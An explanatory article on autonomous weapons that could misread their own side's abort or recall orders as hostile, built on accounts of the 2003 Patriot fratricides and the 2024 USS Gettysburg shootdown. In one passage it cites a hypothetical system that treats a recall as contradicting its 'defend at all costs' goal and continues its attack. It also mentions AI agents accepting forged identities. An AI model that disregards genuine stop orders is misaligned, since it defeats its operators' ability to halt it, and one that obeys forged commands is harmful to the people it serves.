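# Autonomous weapons that could misread their own side's abort and recall orders as hostile

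## How weapons identify friends and check orders

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some can still receive messages after launch. Among the most important are stop orders, which end or prevent an attack. An abort breaks off an attack under way, and a recall is an order to give up the mission and return or stand down.

In a hypothetical case, an armed drone is twenty minutes from an enemy radar site when headquarters learns that its own troops have just captured the site. An operator sends a recall, which a friendly aircraft relays to the drone. The drone's software marks the message as an enemy forgery and discards it, and the drone continues to the target. The result is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, even though no part has broken. The radio worked, and the software handled the message as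 its designers wanted it to handle forgeries.

The case is invented, and it needs careful wording because it is easy to picture the drone as a wary soldier. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines execute processes and do not decide or choose anything. On this view, saying that a drone treats a recall as a trick means that some piece of software put the message into a category that leads to no action. The useful question is which piece of software did so, and on what input.

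### Which weapons could misread an order

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that autonomous weapons have no universally agreed definition, and that the most commonly cited one comes from the 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which run by themselves while a person watches and can override them (DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version dropped "human". The change is smaller than it looks, because the directive defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, but no new text had been made public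 by early December.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The distinction is partly a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still made the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

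A weapon can misread a stop order as hostile only if it can receive one, and several autonomous weapons could not. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes two of them in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule on the deep sea floor. Its sonar listened for submarines, and when it detected a hostile one, it released the torpedo without human approval. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so CAPTOR is not officially an autonomous weapon. LOCAAS was a small flying munition for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its list of approved targets.

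LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A data link would have let an operator decide whether the weapon should continue, but CNAS notes that it would also have added cost and "new operational vulnerabilities". Nobody can recall a weapon without a link, but a link gives the enemy a channel for sending false orders. Designers therefore have to add checks, which can also reject genuine orders.

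### Three separate functions

Discussions of how a weapon tells friend from enemy involve three functions that are easily confused. They take different inputs, and one can fail without affecting the others.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems identify friendly craft by radio. An interrogator, usually working alongside a radar, sends a coded signal towards an object. If the object is a friendly craft, an onboard transponder returns a coded reply. The interrogator checks the reply and, if it is correct, marks the object as a friend. Air forces introduced IFF during the Second World War, when radar showed friendly and enemy aircraft as the same kind of blip.

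IFF can only label an object "friend" or "unknown"; it cannot establish that the object is an enemy. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken or carries the wrong code, and a civilian light aircraft may have no transponder at all. Classifying an unknown object as an enemy requires either further evidence or a rule that treats silence as hostile. Such a rule can lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft that fails to answer.

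As in the invented recall, IFF equipment can reject a genuine message from its own side because the message might be false. Some German wartime sets replied to any signal in the right form, and the British used this to find the aircraft carrying them. Later military transponders therefore check a signal before replying. A transponder set to the wrong code ignores genuine signals from its own side, and the aircraft then shows up as unknown. Equipment that rejects messages in this way has been in service for decades, on a small scale and by design.

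A threat classifier is software that assigns a detected object to a type, such as aircraft or missile, from its movement, signals or appearance. It uses sensor data such as a radar track, a heat image or a sound. The older kind, as CNAS describes it, compares the features of a possible target with a library of approved targets, and if nothing matches, the weapon does not attack. Newer kinds learn patterns from large sets of examples. Older and newer kinds both produce a label, often with a measure of confidence.

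Wood and Rebera imagine a classifier that security staff use to flag threats. Because of some quirk in its training data, it flags an unarmed person. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. An autonomous weapon using the same classifier would have no guard to catch the error. But people are not a reliable benchmark. An analysis that CNAS cites attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to target misidentification, mostly by human operators.

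An ordinary target classifier sorts objects and has no input for messages. A recall order arrives as data over the radio, so even a bad classifier cannot mistake it for an enemy trick. The nearest thing to an exception comes from road traffic. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a self-driving car's software can misread an altered stop sign as a speed limit. The example does not carry over to weapons, because the stop sign is an object in front of the car's camera, while stop orders to weapons travel by radio.

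Command authentication checks that an incoming order comes from an authorised sender, is unaltered, and is not an old message sent again. In outline, the sender's equipment uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text of the order, and sends the code with it. The weapon's equipment tests whether the code matches the text and the key. They will not match if an enemy has changed a single character or guessed the key wrongly. A sequence number or timestamp in the message shows whether it is new. The output is "accept" or "reject".

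A forged order fails the check, but so does a genuine one that interference damaged on the way or that an operator sent with last week's key, and a rejection does not show which of these occurred. Acceptance proves only that someone holding the key sent the message. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions signals that are "cryptographically valid but false". An order from someone with the authority to give it can also fail the check. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, counts authority among the things a commander has, alongside responsibility and accountability. A deputy who takes over after a headquarters is destroyed may have full authority to recall a drone but no working key.

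### Three routes to a misread order

A misread stop order therefore needs a specific route through the software, and there are three plausible ones.

The simplest way a weapon could misread a recall order is failed authentication. The recall is genuine, but the weapon's equipment rejects it because the key, clock or message is wrong. In most designs, the equipment then drops the message and the mission continues. Whether this amounts to treating the order as an enemy deception depends on what the designers made a rejection trigger. If the equipment only drops the message, the weapon has no representation of an enemy trick. If a rejection also raises an alarm, or makes the software stricter with later messages on the same channel, the operator's second and third attempts are less likely to be accepted than the first.

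A recall can also pass authentication and still be rejected because an anomaly detector or a reasoning model classifies it as a deception. An anomaly detector is software that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, recommends using both cryptographic authentication and continuous anomaly detection against spoofing, which means sending a false signal made to look genuine. The advice is sound for cars, but in a weapon the detector could reject a genuine recall that authentication had accepted. A genuine recall has many of the features of an anomaly, since it is rare, contradicts the weapon's current mission, and may come late, by a backup channel, from a sender the weapon has not heard from before, in an area full of jamming. A competent forger's message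 would have much the same features.

Reasoning models, such as the large language models behind AI agents, give a weapon more grounds to reject a genuine order because they can weigh what the order means as well as how it looks. Engineers usually worry about the opposite risk, that a system will accept a forged order. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes cars in which one AI agent takes in the user's wishes and another plans the driving. When an attacker impersonates a trusted source, the planning agent "treats the forged identity as legitimate". An obvious remedy is to make such an agent more suspicious of instructions, but it will then reject more genuine ones.

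Military habits of command could also make a weapon more likely to reject an abort or recall order. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which the commander states an intent and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues argue that as robots become more autonomous, humans move from controlling them towards commanding them. A weapon that tested each new message against the commander's stated intent would accept almost every message except one that reversed that intent.

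In the last route, the weapon's software classifies the aircraft, vehicle or station that transmitted the recall as hostile, and so treats the recall as hostile too. Here the threat classifier does matter, but only if other software connects the object it mislabels with the message. Weapons with separate boxes for sensing and radio have no such connection, but newer systems might. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from another Washington think tank, argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike is now itself a weapon system, and that definitions should say so. When a single program holds both the identities and locations of nearby objects and the record of who sent each message, an error in one can cause an error in the other.

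Mistaking the relay for an enemy has the worst consequences, because the weapon may attack the relay as well as ignore it. Weapons have already mistaken friendly objects for hostile ones, as when American Patriot batteries shot down British and American aircraft in 2003. Vignard gives a reason to expect more such errors: weapons from different suppliers run different algorithms and may behave in unforeseen ways when they meet, including firing on their own side.

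### Two lookalikes

All three routes look the same from headquarters, because the operator sends a recall and the drone keeps flying. Two other failures also look like this, but neither involves any misreading.

In one kind of failure, the order never arrives. The weapon may have flown out of range, or the enemy may be jamming the channel. An uncrewed craft that no longer receives its operator's signals is in a state called lost link. Wood and Rebera warn that beyond connection range there may be no one who can halt a mistaken attack. Vignard asked in 2017 whether anyone could recall, or at least shut down, a weapon that loiters for a long time with poor communications. The Russian V2U, a drone that Just Security dates to February 2025, can work where radio control is impossible, and reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator. An order can also arrive too late. The American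 CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions that each pick out a vehicle and attack within seconds of release.

There is some reason to think that weapons fail to receive recall orders more often than they misread them as hostile. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that blocking a signal often comes down to jamming, which may be easier than fabricating a valid, authenticated message. An enemy who wants a drone to carry on towards the wrong target need only interfere with the recall channel, unless the drone works on expiring authority, meaning permission to attack that lapses unless someone renews it. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it came out, lists degraded communications separately from spoofing among the things that can go wrong with such weapons.

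In the other similar failure, the weapon's software accepts the order as genuine but gives it less weight than the mission. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a conflict cools down and commanders try to recall an autonomous unit, but the system interprets the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs" and continues. The paper reports no test of this scenario. Unlike the drone's fault, this one lies in the goal the designers gave the system. Better authentication would not help, because the failure does not depend on doubt about who sent the recall.

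To tell the five apart, an investigator needs the weapon's internal log.

| Failure | What a complete log would contain |
|---|---|
| Failed authentication | A received message and a failed check |
| Judged a deception | A received message, then a suspicion score or a written judgement against it |
| Hostile sender | A received message, a track of the object that sent it, and a hostile label on the track |
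| Order never arrived | No message |
| Outweighed by the mission | A message accepted as genuine, then a plan that does not follow it |

Logs may be incomplete. A munition that reaches its target destroys any records it has not already transmitted. Software made of several AI agents may record its final plan but not the reasons for it, and *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* warns that such gaps make manipulation hard to diagnose. Even a full record may not explain a large learned model's decision, because the people who built the model may be unable to trace how it got from the input to the output.

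### False rejection and false acceptance

Every check described so far can make two kinds of error. False rejection is treating a genuine order or a friend as false or hostile, which was the drone's error. False acceptance is treating a forged order or an enemy as genuine or friendly, as the car does when it obeys an impostor.

Tightening a check against one of these usually raises the other, and the reason is easiest to see with a detector that gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and rejects everything above a threshold *t*. Its two error rates are:

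- false rejection rate = the share of genuine orders that score above *t*
- false acceptance rate = the share of forged orders that score *t* or below

In a made-up example, the detector rejects 2 of every 100 genuine orders and accepts 30 of every 100 forgeries when *t* is 70. The designers decide that 30 is too many and lower *t* to 50. The detector then accepts 8 of every 100 forgeries but rejects 10 of every 100 genuine orders. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the share of genuine orders rejected or increase the share of forgeries accepted. As long as some genuine orders look more suspicious than some forgeries, no threshold brings both error rates to zero.

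A weapon can accept fewer forged orders and also reject fewer genuine ones if its detector gets information that better separates the two. Cryptography does this best, because an enemy without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid code, while an undamaged order sent with the right key always passes. The trade-off then lies in the rules for using the code, such as how old an order may be before the weapon refuses it, how often the keys change, and how many officers must sign. Stricter rules block some forgeries and some uses of stolen keys, but they also make the weapon reject some genuine orders, such as those sent with an expired key.

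Engineers like to stack checks because a forged order must then pass both, but stacking also causes more genuine orders to be rejected. If authentication wrongly rejects a share *a* of genuine orders, an anomaly detector wrongly rejects a share *b*, and the two err independently, then a genuine order that must pass both is rejected with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With *a* at 1% and *b* at 5%, that is just under 6%. If the same jamming tends to trip both checks at once, the total is somewhat lower, though never below the higher of the two individual rates.

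The probability that a particular rejected order was genuine has to be calculated separately, because it depends on how often the enemy sends forgeries as well as on these two rates.

### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence help in judging how realistic the three routes are. Accident reports are the most detailed. Investigators with access to recordings and crews can reconstruct, minute by minute, how a system or its operators came to identify a friend as an enemy, so the reports are the best guide to the hostile-sender route. However, they deal more with aircraft than with orders, and because they cover only accidents, they don't show how many identifications were correct.

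Military records of real orders that went astray bear more directly on recall. They can show that genuine orders do get lost, refused or disbelieved under operational pressure. Where the receiver was a person, the records show how a genuine order can look false to someone trained, but not what software would have done with it.

Experiments can supply the error rates that both of these lack, because the experimenter knows which messages are genuine and can count the mistakes. However, volunteers at a simulator do not face the conditions of war, and a detector that does well on recorded traffic may still fail against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Theory can be used to work out how a machine should respond to an order to stop, given assumed rates of error and forgery. It can show that disbelieving the order would sometimes be the correct inference from the evidence, which suggests that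 better engineering may not eliminate the problem, but the rates must come from other sources.

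## Accident reports: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery. Three airmen died. These incidents show in some detail how software or a pilot can label a friend as an enemy, which is the first step in the hostile-sender route. None of them involved a misread stop order, so they cannot show that a weapon would mistake a recall for an enemy trick.

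A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van in which two operators watch tracks on screens. A track is the system's running record of one object's position and movement. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode makes Patriot an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

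Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He says the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of aircraft, where the risk of misclassifying an object is considerably greater.

The Patriot batteries in Iraq were deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The software classified each of the two aircraft that Patriot shot down as one of these two types of missile.

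### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado shootdown is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March. Accounts differ on the date because it was already 23 March in Kuwait. The crew had checked that their IFF switches were set correctly, and the pilot had just begun the descent.

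A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF interrogation and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

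The software thus counted the lack of an IFF reply towards classifying a target as hostile, and the board concluded that a reply to the encrypted form of IFF, called Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Rules meant to protect aircraft also did not apply to the Tornado, because it appeared on the screen as a missile. For example, FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* quotes a Patriot battery commander as saying that an aircraft in a safe corridor "still cannot be engaged" even if its IFF has failed.

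The reason the Tornado did not reply is less certain. Ground staff had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission. The board's best explanation was a power supply failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

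The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, Mode 1 would presumably have failed too, and the codes would not have helped.

The crew could check little else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

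According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal (2004) reported less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the time before the supposed missile would arrive and the time left once the crew understood what was on the screen. However long the crew had, waiting would have helped if, as the board judged probable, the software had reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

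A person made the final decision to fire. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that this battery needed human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the system's identification. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the British board found those rules too weak to prevent such a mistake. Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

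Parts of this account are open to dispute. According to an early US Army briefing, covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Tornado missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait. But the British board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, and faulted the planners for writing those procedures without considering where the Patriots were.

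Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, raised a more basic objection in The Register's *Patriot missile*. He inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, nobody can be sure what the operators saw or whether their equipment interrogated the Tornado properly. He also asked how software could confuse a subsonic jet with a missile flying at about twice the speed of sound. The board's finding about broad criteria only partly explains this.

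### The F-16

On 24 March an American F-16 was about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, according to a Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt.

The pilot had a correct warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft, but it did not show whose radar it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*) that the pilot may have taken it for an Iraqi one, and had done "the right thing". The Defense Science Board likewise describes the target as a battery "believed to be" an enemy system. IFF was of little use here because the pilot needed to identify a radar, not an aircraft.

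Pilots had slower ways of checking. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that several aircrews caught by a Patriot radar had manoeuvred hard and dropped chaff, which confuses radar. They also radioed the coalition's radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. Those calls were requests to stop an attack that might be about to begin, and they had to pass through a third party. A pilot who waits for an answer takes a risk if the radar is hostile.

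It is unclear what the Patriot crew was doing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported, without giving a source, that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. This may be a garbled account of what happened next, when the F-16's missile struck. A television reporter travelling with the unit, quoted in The Register, said everyone there thought the strike was an Iraqi mortar attack.

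Of the three incidents, the F-16 attack comes closest to a weapon classifying the sender of a recall as hostile. Patriot's software labelled the Tornado and the F/A-18 from their tracks, and neither aircraft's transmissions counted against it. The F-16 pilot attacked a friendly station after apparently concluding from its radio signal that it was an enemy. Software could likewise classify an aircraft relaying a recall as hostile if the designers had made an unidentified transmitter count as evidence of an enemy.

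The comparison is limited because a person drew the conclusion, and because the signal was a radar lock on the pilot's own aircraft, which is threatening whoever sends it, unlike a recall order. The battery was already treating the F-16 as a possible target, so each side had some reason to see the other as an attacker. Vignard warns of much the same situation, in which weapons fire on their own side when they meet, but with software making the decisions on both sides.

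Rules can make such a reaction more likely. DVIDS's *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes* describes two incidents, days apart, in which American pilots patrolling over Iraq in the 1990s fired anti-radiation missiles at suspected Iraqi batteries. Their rules of engagement depended on whether the aircraft's warning equipment indicated that a radar was tracking them. In one case, later analysis did not support the first indications of radar activity.

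### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted every target checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still classify a track and select it for attack, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. One Patriot battery identified his F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the aircraft, also mistook it for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. Because all three agreed, their operators became "increasingly confident", according to the Central Command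 summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

Agreement between two batteries is weak evidence if they run the same software, because both can make the same mistake for the same reason. The second report may then add almost nothing to the first. Scharre argues more generally that copies of an autonomous weapon can all fail in the same way, whereas people err in different ways.

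The Central Command summary did not explain what had misled the operators. Hawley attributes the error to a false ballistic missile track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that this could happen when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. IFF could hardly have corrected the mistake, because neither a false track nor a real ballistic missile would reply to an IFF signal. Published accounts give no figure for the crew's decision time, but Hawley notes that decisions about ballistic missiles usually have to be very quick.

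The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters then told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. This is the closest these incidents come to a misread order. The officer either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which may describe the same order by its effect.

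The equipment carried out this order correctly, and authentication would not have caught the problem, because the order was genuine. The mistake lay in what the order would do in the mode the batteries were in. A stop order could fail in the same way. If "hold" only pauses an attack in the weapon's current mode, the weapon will accept an operator's order to hold and then resume the attack.

The engagement could still have been aborted after launch. UPI (2003) reported that White radioed that he had seen two missiles launched, and died six seconds later. The missiles carried their own radar seekers, and Hawley's reconstruction is that they searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found the F/A-18. An Army board later decided that the officer had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair because the board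 was using hindsight to judge people who had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually said that nobody would face discipline.

The board's criticism shows how much an abort depends on the people who must send it. The operators could have stopped the missiles, but everything on their screens indicated that the target was real.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board's task force studied all three incidents between August 2003 and June 2004. Its full report is classified, and the Pentagon has published only a short summary. The members wrote that, even with access to secret material, they often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, but they identified three shortfalls.

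One was IFF. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". The same trouble had appeared in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The summary does not show how often Mode 4 failed, or whether the fault usually lay in the aircraft, the interrogators or the codes.

Another problem was poor sharing of information. Patriot batteries, airborne radar planes and Navy ships each tracked aircraft, but the links and software needed to combine their tracks were largely missing. The task force members wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

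They also found that Patriot's software, displays and operating rules were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The system ran largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust it, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the batteries encountered nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. No Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times.

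The numbers show how a very rare error can still make up a large share of what a weapon does. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Measured against all coalition flights, the error was tiny:

2 ÷ 41,000 = about 1 in 20,000 sorties

Measured against Patriot's engagements, it was large:

2 ÷ 11 = about 18%

Both figures are correct, and the gap between them comes from how rare real targets were. If *e* is the rate of wrong engagements per friendly sortie, and Patriot fires on every real missile, then

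share of engagements that are fratricide = 41,000*e* ÷ (41,000*e* + 9)

With *e* at 1 in 20,500, the share is 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same number of friendly flights, the share would have been about 0.2% at the same *e*. The system already left more than 99.99% of friendly sorties alone, but with only nine missiles, a share of 1% would have required a 22-fold improvement, to an *e* of about 1 in 450,000.

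These figures are rough because many sorties never came near a Patriot, while others passed several batteries. The task force estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two events. By the usual statistical method, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 170,000. Ding gives a different share, three of 12 engagements, or 25%, by including the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

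The same arithmetic applies to a weapon that checks whether its orders are genuine. If genuine orders greatly outnumber forgeries, most of the orders it rejects can be genuine even when its false rejection rate is low. A designer who looks only at the share of genuine orders accepted will miss this.

### Crews trained to trust the software

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why Patriot crews had accepted the system's output. He was worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the investigators' reports, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train.

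The team found that the problems began long before the war. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but software upgrades had not fully fixed this, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British board described the training in nearly the same words, and added that it had not focused on recognising false alarms.

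Crews trained largely through rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Psychologists call the result automation bias, a tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without checking it. The battery that shot down the Tornado needed its crew's approval to fire, but the crew had been taught not to withhold it. Hawley concluded that Patriot with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon, whatever mode it is in.

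This matters for stop orders because someone has to doubt the machine before sending one. The television reporter with the Patriot unit described operators staring at screens and wondering whether the missiles on them were real. During one such episode, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the command post shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The technician apparently knew something the display did not show, and had to warn the operators in person.

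The researchers disagree about how much difference better crews would have made. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Ding doubts that experience would have helped much, since the operators had so little time and information to overrule the system. He blames the way the Army bought the software, because Raytheon got proper feedback from soldiers only near the end of development, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. Hawley partly agrees. He thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds.

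Scharre and Ding disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the accidents. Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another. Ding replies that exercises and tests had already revealed the weak IFF and the confusion of aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. Ding's argument is more convincing for the Tornado. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Scharre's description more closely, because it resulted from a combination of a false track, a new safety procedure and an ambiguous order. But the false tracks were not a complete surprise, since crews had been seeing them during the war.

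A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. For the Tornado, this is largely compatible with the British findings, because the aircraft did meet the criteria in the software, and the problem was with those criteria.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to the rules. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but left the batteries unable to respond in time to many ballistic missiles, and Hawley judged that it took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the effect of the restriction on missile defence was never tested. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

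Britain concentrated on IFF. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the Royal Air Force would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornados of this type by mid-2007. Command authentication can share the weakness these changes address, because a sender whose equipment has failed or whose key is out of date may not know that the receiver cannot recognise them.

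The Defense Science Board called on the Pentagon to find and fix the faults in Mode 4. A successor, Mode 5, was already in development. The task force heard a briefing on its performance in February 2004, but the public summary includes no results. A more reliable encrypted reply would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that show up as unknown, but it could not have made an unpowered set reply, and it would not have prevented a false missile track.

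The Army rewrote much of Patriot's software and added a coordination centre at battalion level, so that a larger team with a better picture of the airspace could decide whether to fire. Hawley reports that when the Army tested these changes in 2006, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not reached their intended training standard, so it is hard to tell whether the software or the crews' use of it was at fault. Hawley says his team nevertheless came under enormous pressure to support releasing the software and leave the problems for later.

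By 2017 Patriot courses included situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But the courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley writes that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events did not follow the script. The danger was not confined to Patriot. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two Navy F/A-18s as threats and shot one of them down, Task & Purpose reported.

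## Accident reports: friendly aircraft shot down in other operations

In the Gettysburg shootdown, unlike in the Patriot cases, someone on the receiving end asked their own side to stop shooting, and almost five minutes passed without an order to stop. No published account suggests that anyone took the request for an enemy trick. The case shows that a genuine request to stop can fail even among people on the same side who can reach one another by radio.

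### How the cruiser lost track of its own aircraft

USS Gettysburg was running air defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's Aegis weapon system automates much of the tracking of objects and control of missiles, but the captain decided to fire. The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Marine Corps Times (2025), which quotes it at length, puts the shooting at 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024, which was 22 December in the Red Sea.

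Earlier that evening the carrier had launched strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis hit back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes, and that the crew watching its screens did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a joint exercise from ten days to two.

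Four systems that could have helped show the returning jets were friendly all had problems that night. The IFF equipment malfunctioned. Link 16, the data network on which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead also had a faulty radar.

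The IFF trouble was not new. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent faults that sailors described: out-of-date IFF returns stayed on the screen, replies in Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, did not appear, and the equipment failed to match IFF replies with the tracks that ships share. An aircraft could therefore answer correctly in Mode 5 and still show up as unknown because of a fault on the ship.

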